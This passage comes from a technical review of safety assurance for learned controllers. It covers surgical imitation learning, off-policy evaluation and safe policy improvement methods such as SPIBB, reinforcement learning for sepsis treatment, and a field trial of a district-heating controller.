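Extending the controller to children would fall outside this plan because it changes the indications. The special controls also require evidence for children. Raising the maximum dose would need authorisation too.

A network that kept learning while in use would be much harder to fit into such a plan, because data from five clinics would test only the version the company ran on that data. The plan would need to limit how far the network in any pump could change from the tested version, and the company would have to show that every policy within those limits was safe.

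### Surgical robots

Learned controllers for surgery are at a much earlier stage. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. It clipped and cut the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder without human intervention. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training.

The robot learned by imitation. According to *SRT-H* (2025), the team's project page, researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 other pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example after a missed grasp, and showed it how to recover. One policy monitors the operation and issues instructions in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second policy turns these instructions into movements.

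Recovering from errors matters because they accumulate over a long operation. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once, and the first policy corrects the aim.

The experiments compared the full system with reduced versions, such as one without corrective instructions and one without cameras on the robot's wrists. These comparisons can show which parts of the design help, but not whether the robot is as good as a surgeon. Electronics360, a trade publication, reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon but got results comparable to an experienced surgeon's. That is a much weaker comparison than randomly assigning operations to the robot or to surgeons and having reviewers judge the results without knowing who operated.

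Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The organs had no circulating blood and did not move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but dye on a surface is a mild test compared with an artery that starts to bleed.

The next step would be operations on live animals, including some chosen to be difficult because of bleeding or unusual anatomy. STAR, an earlier robot from one of the same researchers, performed keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, according to New Atlas. In the first human patients, the robot could perform one step at a time while a surgeon watched, ready to take over immediately. The researchers would need to count every takeover and work out what would have happened without it, to avoid crediting the robot with operations that the surgeon had saved.

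A randomised trial could then compare surgeons using the robot with surgeons working without it. Comparing operating time and minor complications would take only a few hundred patients. Comparing rates of the most feared complication, an injury to the main bile duct, would take far more. If surgeons cause this injury in 3 of every 1,000 operations, the robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A direct comparison to show that the robot's rate is at most 50% higher than the surgeons' would take about 25,000 operations in each group. Surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year in the United States, so a national registry could eventually collect this evidence, but only after many patients had had robotic operations.

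Learned controllers may be easier to introduce first as assistants to a surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates policies for suture following, in which a robot manages the thread while the surgeon stitches, and concludes that this kind of assistance is a feasible target for imitation learning. The surgeon still holds the needle and can stop if the robot pulls the thread the wrong way.

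## Can logged data show that a learned policy is no worse?

GLUCOSE, the insulin program trained on records from cardiac surgery, had a better estimated reward than the clinicians on patients it never treated. Off-policy evaluation produces this kind of estimate by using data from one policy to predict how another would have performed. It is attractive where a trial of an untested controller could hurt someone, and hospitals, pump makers and road agencies already have the records. Safe policy improvement methods also use the records to train a new policy, while limiting the probability that it is worse than the existing one.

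The usual criterion for a candidate $\pi_C$ and an incumbent $\pi_I$ is

$$P\big(J(\pi_C)\ge J(\pi_I)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\zeta$ is the largest acceptable loss, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a larger loss. The criterion resembles a non-inferiority test with $\zeta$ as the margin. If the return is the hours per day that a patient's glucose stays in range, $\zeta$ might be half an hour and $\delta$ 5%.

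The probability describes the method rather than any particular policy. If 100 hospitals each collected their own records and applied the method, no more than about five should end up with a policy under which patients lose over half an hour a day. A method that always returned the incumbent would meet the criterion perfectly, so a useful method must also find improvements.

### Reweighting the records

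Importance sampling, which also makes simulated crash tests more efficient, is the most direct way to evaluate a candidate from an incumbent's records. Suppose clinicians give a certain kind of patient a large dose 20% of the time and a small dose 80% of the time, while the candidate would always give the large dose. An analyst counts each large-dose record five times (1/0.2) and ignores the rest. For records with $T$ decisions each, the estimate from $n$ records is

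$$\hat J(\pi_C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_C(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_I(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $R_i$ is the return in record $i$ and the product is that record's weight. The estimate is right on average, and the analyst does not need a model of how patients respond to insulin. But the analyst has to know how likely the incumbent was to take each action, and the incumbent must sometimes have taken the actions that the candidate prefers.

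The product makes the estimate unreliable when there are many decisions. Suppose the incumbent chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps. A deterministic candidate, which always takes the same action in the same situation, would match a record at every step with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A million records would contain about one match on average, and there is a 39% chance that they would contain none. Each match would have a weight of 1,048,576. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and there are two matches, each with a return of 0.7, the estimate is about 1.47, which is higher than any policy could achieve.

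Candidates closer to the incumbent are much easier to evaluate. The effective sample size, here the number of records divided by the average squared weight, roughly measures how easy a candidate is to evaluate. The table shows it for a million 20-step records when the candidate prefers one of the two actions at every step.

| Candidate's probability of its preferred action | Effective number of records |
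|---|---|
| 50% (same as the incumbent) | 1,000,000 |
| 60% | 456,000 |
| 75% | 11,500 |
| 90% | 50 |
| 100% | 1 |

A test based on these estimates therefore favours candidates that resemble the incumbent, even if a very different policy would be better. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) proposes deploying several different policies at once, all of which have passed the safety test, so that the next set of records covers more possibilities. This would be practical for online advertisements, but a hospital would have to justify treating similar patients under several policies.

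Better estimators exist, but they cannot make up for missing data. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This prevents impossible values but introduces some bias, and if only one record matches the learned policy, the estimate is just that record's return. A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model of the process. A good model reduces the estimate's variance, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the weights are right.

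### Permission to return nothing

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned importance sampling into a procedure for choosing a new policy. The user sets a minimum performance and a value of $\delta$. For a replacement, the minimum could be the incumbent's average return minus $\zeta$. The program then takes three steps:

1. It sets aside four-fifths of the records for testing.
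2. It searches the remaining fifth for one candidate that it expects to perform well and pass the test.
3. It uses the test records to calculate a lower confidence limit on the candidate's performance. If the limit reaches the minimum, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

In the last case the incumbent stays in place, so a shortage of data leads to no change rather than a bad one.

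Testing many candidate policies would raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck, as with repeated trials of a retrained pump network. This problem is avoided by testing only one candidate, on fresh records.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the lower limit. A concentration inequality assumes only that the weighted returns are non-negative, but it often gives a very low limit. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a bell curve, and a bootstrap estimates the distribution by resampling the records 2,000 times. The t-test and bootstrap usually need less data, but their error rate can exceed $\delta$, so Thomas and colleagues call methods that use them "semi-safe". They tested all three on artificial data with a few very large values, as weighted returns often have. Over 100,000 trials at each sample size, the inequality never gave a limit that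 was too high, while the bootstrap did so about 5% of the time, as intended. The t-test's error rate started lower and rose towards 5% as the samples grew.

The risk adds up if an organisation repeats the procedure. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy at no more than $2\delta$ over any number of updates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$ for $k$ updates. A company that updates its controller monthly with $\delta$ at 5% could therefore face up to a 60% chance of accepting a bad policy within a year. The limit would be 46% if the updates were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown that the lower figure applies. To keep the yearly risk at or below 5%, the company would have to set $\delta$ to about 0.4% for each update.

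### Comparing both policies in the same world

A second family of methods uses the records to build a model of the process. For each state and action, the model contains estimated transition probabilities and a bound on their error. These estimates and bounds define a set of possible processes that probably contains the true one.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, criticise the obvious way to use such a set, comparing the candidate's worst case with the incumbent's best case. Suppose an analyst does not know whether traffic at a junction will be light or heavy. In light traffic the incumbent scores 12 and the candidate 13, and in heavy traffic they score 8 and 9. The candidate is better by one point either way, but the test compares its 9 with the incumbent's 12 and rejects it, just as it would reject an exact copy of the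 incumbent.

Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies in the same possible process each time. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{M\in\Xi}\big(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_I)\big),$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible processes and $J_M$ is the expected return in process $M$. The guaranteed gain is never negative, because copying the incumbent gives zero. This approach also allows a partial replacement, in which the new policy departs from the incumbent only in states where the data are good enough. High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects the whole candidate.

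Sometimes only a randomised policy has a guaranteed gain. In one of their examples, action A beats the incumbent by one point under the first of two possible processes and equals it under the second, while action B does the reverse. Always choosing A or always choosing B guarantees no gain, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees a gain of half a point on average. The mathematics is sound, but a doctor might object to a program that chooses a patient's treatment at random.

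Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues propose a shortcut that treats the incumbent's transition probabilities as exactly known. This makes most sense when the incumbent always takes the same action in a given state, because the records contain many examples of that action. If the incumbent sometimes tries every action, the shortcut treats all the transition probabilities as known and so ignores all the uncertainty.

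### Falling back on the incumbent

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced a simpler method, usually called SPIBB. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the logged data. If an action occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in a state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the incumbent. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.

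Suppose a state occurs 1,000 times in the records, and the incumbent took three actions 600, 350 and 50 times. The actions' estimated values are 10, 12 and 20, and the count threshold is 100. A "greedy" program always takes the third action, because it has the highest estimate. SPIBB keeps the third action at the incumbent's 5% and moves the other 95% to the second. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the third action's high estimate were due to chance in those 50 cases and its true value were 4.

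| Policy | Probability of each action | Estimated value | Value if the third action is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60%, 35%, 5% | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Greedy | 0%, 0%, 100% | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| SPIBB | 0%, 95%, 5% | 12.4 | 11.6 |

SPIBB gains 1.2 points over the incumbent in both columns. Both policies take the third action equally often, so an error in its estimated value cancels out of the comparison. The gain still depends on the estimates of 10 and 12, which are based on hundreds of cases. In a process with many states, changing the action in one state also changes which states follow, so the program repeats the calculation until the policy stops changing.

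A variant of SPIBB is allowed to reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. If the third action's estimated value were 2 instead of 20, SPIBB would still have to take it 5% of the time, for an overall estimate of 11.5. The variant would drop the action, raising the overall estimate to 12. Laroche and colleagues could not prove that the variant is safe, but in their experiments it was safer than the original.

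#### A budget instead of a threshold

A fixed threshold treats an action with 99 observations quite differently from one with 101. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget for each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change that satisfies

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_C(a|s)-\pi_I(a|s)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

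where $e(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about an action and falls with the square root of its count. In the example, moving ten percentage points from the first action to the third uses about twice as much of the budget as moving them to the second. The program may still choose the third action because its estimated value is so high. That move would raise the overall estimate by 1 point, but if the third action were really worth 4, it would lower the true value by 0.6.

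Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe under an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the assumption is unreasonable. If a state leads to two others with equal probability, the records contain about half as many visits to each of them as to the first state. Uncertainty therefore grows by a factor of about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, but at a discount factor of 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of only about 1.05. Scholl and colleagues then added a condition that makes a version of the method provably safe. By then, at least two other works had repeated the original claim, so a safety case that cites a theorem should also explain why its assumptions hold for the controller in question.

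#### When nobody can write down the incumbent's policy

SPIBB needs the probability with which the incumbent policy chooses each action, and nobody knows these probabilities for a hospital's doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the frequencies in the records and prove that a guarantee still holds, with larger values of $\zeta$ and $\delta$. The addition to $\zeta$ can be large. In a process with 25 states, five actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, returns lie between −20 and 20. With 10,000 records and an extra 2 percentage points on $\delta$, the formula adds about 5.6 to $\zeta$. Reducing this to 0.56 would take a million records.

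In experiments by Simão and colleagues, estimating the incumbent's action probabilities reduced performance only slightly. In a test by Sharma, Benac and colleagues (*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, 2024), using estimated probabilities made SPIBB's worst results clearly worse. Their alternative does not need the incumbent's probabilities for training. It recommends an action only if the records contain it often enough and its estimated value is at least the incumbent's average value in that state. Otherwise, it defers to the incumbent.

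In the three-action example, this method would always recommend the second action, because the third occurs too rarely and the first is worth less than the incumbent's average of 11.2. The recommendation is worth 12 whatever the third action's true value.

Sharma and colleagues also applied a version of their method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method they tried whose estimated performance exceeded the doctors'. Because it proposed so few changes, a hospital committee could review them one by one, which is an advantage for assurance. But the result is only an off-policy estimate, since no patient received the recommended treatment.

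### How much data the guarantees need

For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove that the loss exceeds the following amount with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat J(\pi_C)-\hat J(\pi_I)\big).$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the size of the expected return, and the last bracket is the improvement the model predicts.

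Scholl and colleagues checked what the first term requires in a small test problem, in which a boat floats on a river divided into 25 squares and the paddler has five possible actions. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to a waterfall, but a boat that goes over it has to start again. The incumbent scores 29.8 and the best possible policy 43.1. They calculate that to guarantee a loss of at most 8 points, more than a quarter of the incumbent's score, the records must contain an action 1,832,114 times in a given state before SPIBB may change how often it chooses that action there. (Entering their figures and a $\delta$ of 5% into the formula gives about 2.07 million.) They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the incumbent.

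When Scholl and colleagues chose the threshold for performance instead, they set it at 7. The first term of the bound is then about 4,300 points in a problem where returns lie between 0 and 80, so the bound guarantees nothing. Similarly, in Laroche and colleagues' comparison, high-confidence policy improvement performed best with $\delta$ set to 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of failure.

The methods can still be useful without a meaningful guarantee. Scholl and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of results. By this measure, SPIBB and related methods did far better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the river problem. But this test works only where researchers can calculate every policy's true performance, which they can do for a simulated river but not for a hospital.

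The next table compares guaranteed and actual performance on the river for two other methods, with settings meant to make the guarantees hold at least 99% of the time. The incumbent here acts at random more often and scores 29.5. The first method is the corrected Soft-SPIBB with an error formula that accounts for how much returns vary. The second, DUIPI, lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions.

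| Recorded steps | Corrected Soft-SPIBB: guaranteed | Average of worst 1% | DUIPI: guaranteed | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

DUIPI needs about 100,000 steps to guarantee that it matches the incumbent, or 800 for each combination of state and action. This guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on an approximate formula for the uncertainty and assumes that the estimated values are normally distributed. Corrected Soft-SPIBB never guarantees the incumbent's score in this test, even though it performs better than the incumbent.

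Real control problems are much larger. A junction with eight approach lanes, each holding zero to ten cars, has about 214 million possible states, not counting the state of the signal. The threshold SPIBB requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because its bound contains the factor $2^{|S|}$ inside the logarithm. With 1,000 states instead of 25, the threshold would be about 27 times as high.

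Some later methods reduce the amount of data needed. In the method of Sharma and colleagues, the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of state-action pairs that occur often in the records. They extend it to continuous measurements such as blood pressure by treating similar patients as if they were in the same state, which adds an error term that depends on how alike the patients are. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) instead uses known relationships between transition probabilities. For example, if cars arrive on one road at the same rate whichever other road has a green light, an analyst can estimate that rate from all the records together. The reduction in data depends on the relationship being true, so engineers would have to justify it in the safety case.

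### Two tests from sepsis

Treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become a common test for these methods. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about doses and timing, which gives researchers different treatments to compare.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and defined 25 actions by combining five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors. The program learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and recommended a combination every four hours. Off-policy evaluation estimated a higher value for its policy than for the clinicians'. In a separate set of hospital records,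 deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

This evidence is open to two criticisms. The first is that the effective sample size may be tiny. If doctors chose the recommended combination 30% of the time, they would match ten recommendations in a row for only about six patients in a million, so 17,000 admissions would probably contain no complete match. An analyst can avoid weights of zero by assuming that the program sometimes gives other doses, but the estimate then describes a slightly different policy, and a few patients may still determine most of the estimate.

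The second criticism is that a hidden confounder may influence both the treatment and the outcome. If a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest, a doctor may give more of a drug than the program would. If the patient then dies, the records make the larger dose look harmful. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, discusses both problems. It advises readers of such studies to ask whether the program had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, and how much of the data bore on the proposed policy.

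In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a program to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. They developed it on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on more than 10,000 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The program would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would have started it while they were on lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose doctors had acted as the program recommends had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

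This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had. The program makes one kind of decision, a doctor can understand the rule, and the result held in hospitals that were not used in training. But the adjustment covers only what the hospitals recorded. Suppose an unrecorded warning sign is present in 40% of the patients treated as the rule recommends and 60% of the others. If half the patients with the sign die and a quarter of those without it do, mortality would be 35% in the first group and 40% in the second. The odds ratio would then be about 0.81 even if the timing of vasopressin made no difference.

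A larger database would not solve this problem, because the additional records would lack the warning sign too. The study gives doctors a good reason to run a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to adopt the rule without one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a tight guarantee on average return can hold while a serious hazard becomes more common. Suppose an insulin policy earns 1 point for each hour with glucose in range and loses 100 points for each severe episode of low glucose. A candidate that adds 200 hours in range and one severe episode per year gains 100 points and passes. Small gains for most patients can also outweigh a large loss for a few.

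*SNPL* (2025) addresses this by setting limits on several outcomes at once. The user names a goal, such as time in range, and "guardrails", such as time below 54 mg/dL. The program considers only policies whose lower confidence limits satisfy every guardrail and picks the one that does best on the goal. If none qualifies, it returns the existing policy. It also adds random noise when narrowing down the candidates, which limits how closely the selection can fit chance patterns in the data. A regulator could require a guardrail for each important hazard, but the records would need to contain enough harmful events to estimate each guardrail outcome.

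In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out that a policy is safe under SPIBB only relative to an incumbent that is assumed to be safe. They add a shield, which removes dangerous actions while the program computes the policy. The user marks the unsafe states and the target states. The program uses the logged data to calculate a range for every transition probability, then works out the worst-case chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one. It forbids any action for which this chance is too low. In most experiments on four test problems, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data.

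Very rare hazards remain a problem for the shield. Suppose the records show that an action has never led directly to a collision, and an engineer wants 99.9% confidence that it does so less than once in 1,000 uses. With the formula that Galesloot and colleagues chose for its simplicity, the engineer would need about 3.8 million recorded uses. With an exact calculation, like the one behind the rule of three, about 7,000 would be enough, so better statistics could help considerably. The shield also considers only the risk from the present state onwards, so a long series of individually acceptable actions could still add up to a high total risk.

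#### A stable and fully recorded process

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the records. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the process changes over time. The AI Clinician learned from patients admitted between 2001 and 2012, and hospitals have changed how they treat sepsis since then. A new controller can also change the process. For example, drivers may switch routes in response to a learned signal, and the old records cannot show how many will.

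The records must also contain whatever the incumbent used to make its decisions. When the incumbent is a program, engineers can log every input. But a program usually gives the same response to the same input, so its records don't show what would have happened under the alternatives. Doctors vary their treatment, but partly for reasons they don't write down. A manufacturer could avoid both problems by adding small random variations to an existing pump's doses, within a range that doctors consider equally good, and recording the probability of each. The data would be sound for evaluating small changes, but not for evaluating a policy that goes outside that range.

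#### Five per cent is not a failure rate

A $\delta$ of 5% is not directly comparable with the EU railway target of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour, although it looks much laxer. The railway target limits how often equipment fails, while $\delta$ limits the chance that the method returns a policy worse than the user allowed. $\delta$ does not limit how bad that policy could be. A regulator who accepts a $\delta$ of 5% therefore accepts up to a 5% chance of an unknown amount of harm, unless further tests follow.

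SPIBB's threshold rises slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. In the river problem, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a billion raises the threshold by only about 70%, whereas reducing the permitted loss from 8 points to 0.8 raises it a hundredfold. But the one-in-a-billion figure is valid only if the process is stable and the records are complete. If an engineer is 99% sure of these assumptions, no formula applied to the same records can remove the remaining 1% doubt.

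## Where does reinforcement learning fall short of assurance practice?

SPIBB and similar methods offer guarantees about one number, the expected return, but a safety case needs evidence for many separate claims. Engineers have to state what the controller must do and show that their simulator resembles the real process. They also have to test the version they will deploy, in the situations it will encounter, and compare it with a controller already in use. RL makes all of this harder, although some of the difficulties are no worse than for other neural networks.

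### Rewards and requirements

In conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace the source code to requirements. If a requirement changes, they know which code to rewrite and which tests to repeat. In a neural network, they cannot identify which weights implement a particular requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard for machine learning, lists this loss of traceability among the gaps in current certification methods.

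RL adds a further problem because training maximises a single number. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a heating network in Darmstadt, Germany. Its reward combines the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for events such as wrong temperatures and switching machines on. If the penalty for low temperature were 5 cents per degree per hour, the controller would let the water run 2 degrees too cold for an hour whenever that saved more than 10 cents. A requirement that the water never fall below 45 °C must hold however much breaking it would save.

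The weights in a reward can also hide behaviour that operators care about. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-tested learned programs that decide how many copies of a service run in a data centre and on which machines. One program's cost function gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting service targets, 0.09 to computing resources and 0.01 to reconfigurations. The program made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test period, against 56 for a simple threshold rule. The threshold rule scored 99 units better on the cost function, and raising the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30 increased this lead to 487.

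A reward that exactly matches the owner's aim may not train a controller well. *Evaluation of reinforcement learning and model predictive control for apartment heating* (Tarvainen, Hirvijoki and Laukkanen, 2026) examines heating with a heat pump and a water tank. A reward based on the real aim, minimising cost, was ineffective for training, and one that encouraged active use of the tank and maximised profit worked better. Because the reward that trains the best policy may differ from the owner's aim, the safety case needs its own list of requirements.

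Constrained RL keeps some requirements apart from the reward. The program looks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_k(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for each requirement } k,$$

where $C_k$ is the expected total of some harm, such as minutes below 45 °C, and $d_k$ is its limit. This makes each requirement visible and testable, but the limits apply to averages. If the limit is an average of one minute a day, a policy that lets the water run too cold for six hours once a year still complies.

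### The Darmstadt heating network

The heating network serves a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It has two gas-burning units that produce heat and electricity, a boiler, a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge, and a buffer tank. The water should reach 70 °C during production and 55 °C when it only heats the building. The researchers chose this network partly because the weather hardly affects it, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

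Every three minutes, the learned policy picks one of three settings for each of the four devices it controls, giving 81 possible combinations. A mask keeps the heat and power units running for at least three hours once they start. If the buffer tank gets too hot or too cold, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within its limits.

The researchers trained the policy in a simulator they had calibrated with measurements from the plant. Over a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured ones for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

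The next table compares both controllers over 90 simulated days and three days on the real plant.

| Measure | Simulated: rules | Simulated: RL | Real: rules | Real: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
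| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real plant, it cost 4% more to run than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It still did better only on emissions, by about 1%.

Three days are too short to show that RL costs more. The difference is only 0.3 cents, the two real tests began with different tank temperatures, and Lademann and colleagues do not report how much results vary between three-day periods. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The real and simulated tests also covered different periods, so simulator error may not explain the whole gap between their results. Researchers could check this by simulating the same three days as the real tests, starting from the measured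 tank temperatures.

A better design would run both controllers at the same time. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues did this with heating controllers in three identical buildings (*Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*). Few factories have a second, identical heating plant, but a company with many similar buildings could do the same.

#### What the policy learned

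The policy kept the heat store constantly switched on, alternating frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the plant stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest three related causes: the policy received no forecasts, the reward weights may not have favoured long-term savings enough, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future.

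A small change in the discount factor can greatly change how much later savings count. With a decision every three minutes, tomorrow's electricity price is 480 decisions away. At a discount factor of 0.99, a saving a day ahead counts for less than 1% of the same saving now ($0.99^{480}\approx0.008$). For it to count half as much, the factor would have to be about 0.9986.

#### Why the simulator misled the researchers

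The rule-based controller had the same temperature shortfall, 1.1 K, in simulation and in reality. The gap was probably larger for RL because training selects whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 100 policies, far fewer than RL can search, would all really cost 8.3 cents, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random error of typically 0.4 cents. The policy that looks best will appear to cost about 7.3 cents, although it is no better than the others.

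A policy's score in its own training simulator is biased evidence. Developers can reduce the bias by testing the policy in a second simulator that another team built from different data, much as the testers of ACAS X used a separate encounter model.

Testers also need to validate a simulator's predictions of the quantities that appear in the requirements. The Darmstadt simulator predicted total energy use fairly well, but hourly errors can cancel out in a total. An accurate total is also weak evidence that the simulator can predict whether the water in the buffer tank will be hot enough at a particular moment.

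Most other heating studies rely on simulations or short trials, according to Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026) in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control in district heating*, so they provide little evidence from longer use. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods in real home heating. RL needed less engineering work, but with some loss of model accuracy and robustness. One difficulty was that the equipment did not always carry out the action the policy chose.

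### Retraining and old evidence

Two training runs can produce different policies because each starts with random weights and tries random actions. The policy's early actions also determine which situations it learns from next, so small differences can grow. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, all runs at least use the same examples.

Developers can repeat a training run exactly by reusing the same random numbers, hardware and software. This does not help much when a change to the plant requires them to retrain. Lademann and colleagues point out that industrial energy systems change continually, as machines wear out and companies add equipment or switch to new tariffs. Each change may require a revised simulator, a new training run and a new search for good training settings.

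Tests of a frozen policy provide evidence only about that policy, not about the one that replaces it after retraining. If one training run in ten produces a policy with a serious fault that the standard tests miss, a company that retrains once a year has a 65% chance of releasing at least one faulty policy in ten years ($1-0.9^{10}$). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten produces such a policy, the company would have to train about 30 policies, examine each far more thoroughly than the standard tests do, and find no serious fault in any of them. This is practical for a small simulated junction, but not for a driving network that takes weeks to train.

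Freezing a policy can also make earlier evidence irrelevant. One of the programs that Khilji and colleagues re-tested is designed to keep learning in service. Freezing it raised its average cost in normal conditions from 204 units to 609. When data arrived ten seconds late, the learning version's cost was 965 units lower than that of a simple threshold rule, but the frozen version's was 234 units higher. A company that froze this program to ease approval would have to test it again from the beginning.

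### Situations that the policy creates

A controller's decisions affect which situations it meets next, whereas a vision network's misreading of one test photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A new control policy can therefore make rare situations common. In Darmstadt, constant switching of the heat store between charging and discharging was normal under RL, but records from the rule-based controller would contain few hours of it.

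A learned policy can change the risk by operating the plant in different conditions, even if nothing else about the plant changes. Suppose a valve sticks only when the heat store is switching rapidly, and then once per 100 hours. If the old controller spends 1% of its time in that condition, the valve sticks once in 10,000 hours and looks reliable on that record. If the learned policy spends 40% of its time there, the valve sticks once in 250 hours.

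Recorded situations are therefore a poor test set for a new controller, and learning by imitation has a related problem. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so a car trained to imitate them may not have learned how to recover from even a slight drift. The developers of the surgical robot SRT-H dealt with this by recording recoveries from bad positions.

Developers can also run the new policy in the simulator, list the situations it often gets into, and check how many appear in the data used to validate the simulator. If the policy spends 40% of its time in conditions that make up 1% of the data, developers need new measurements in those conditions before trusting the simulated results.

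### Comparisons with real controllers

Before replacing a controller, an operator needs to know whether the learned one would cope worse than the existing one with delays, noise and other imperfect conditions. Researchers have often blamed such conditions for the slow adoption of RL. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added them to simulated control tasks in 2020, two leading RL methods failed quickly, even when each disturbance was mild. The existing controller may also struggle with late or noisy data, so these failures alone don't show that the learned one is worse.

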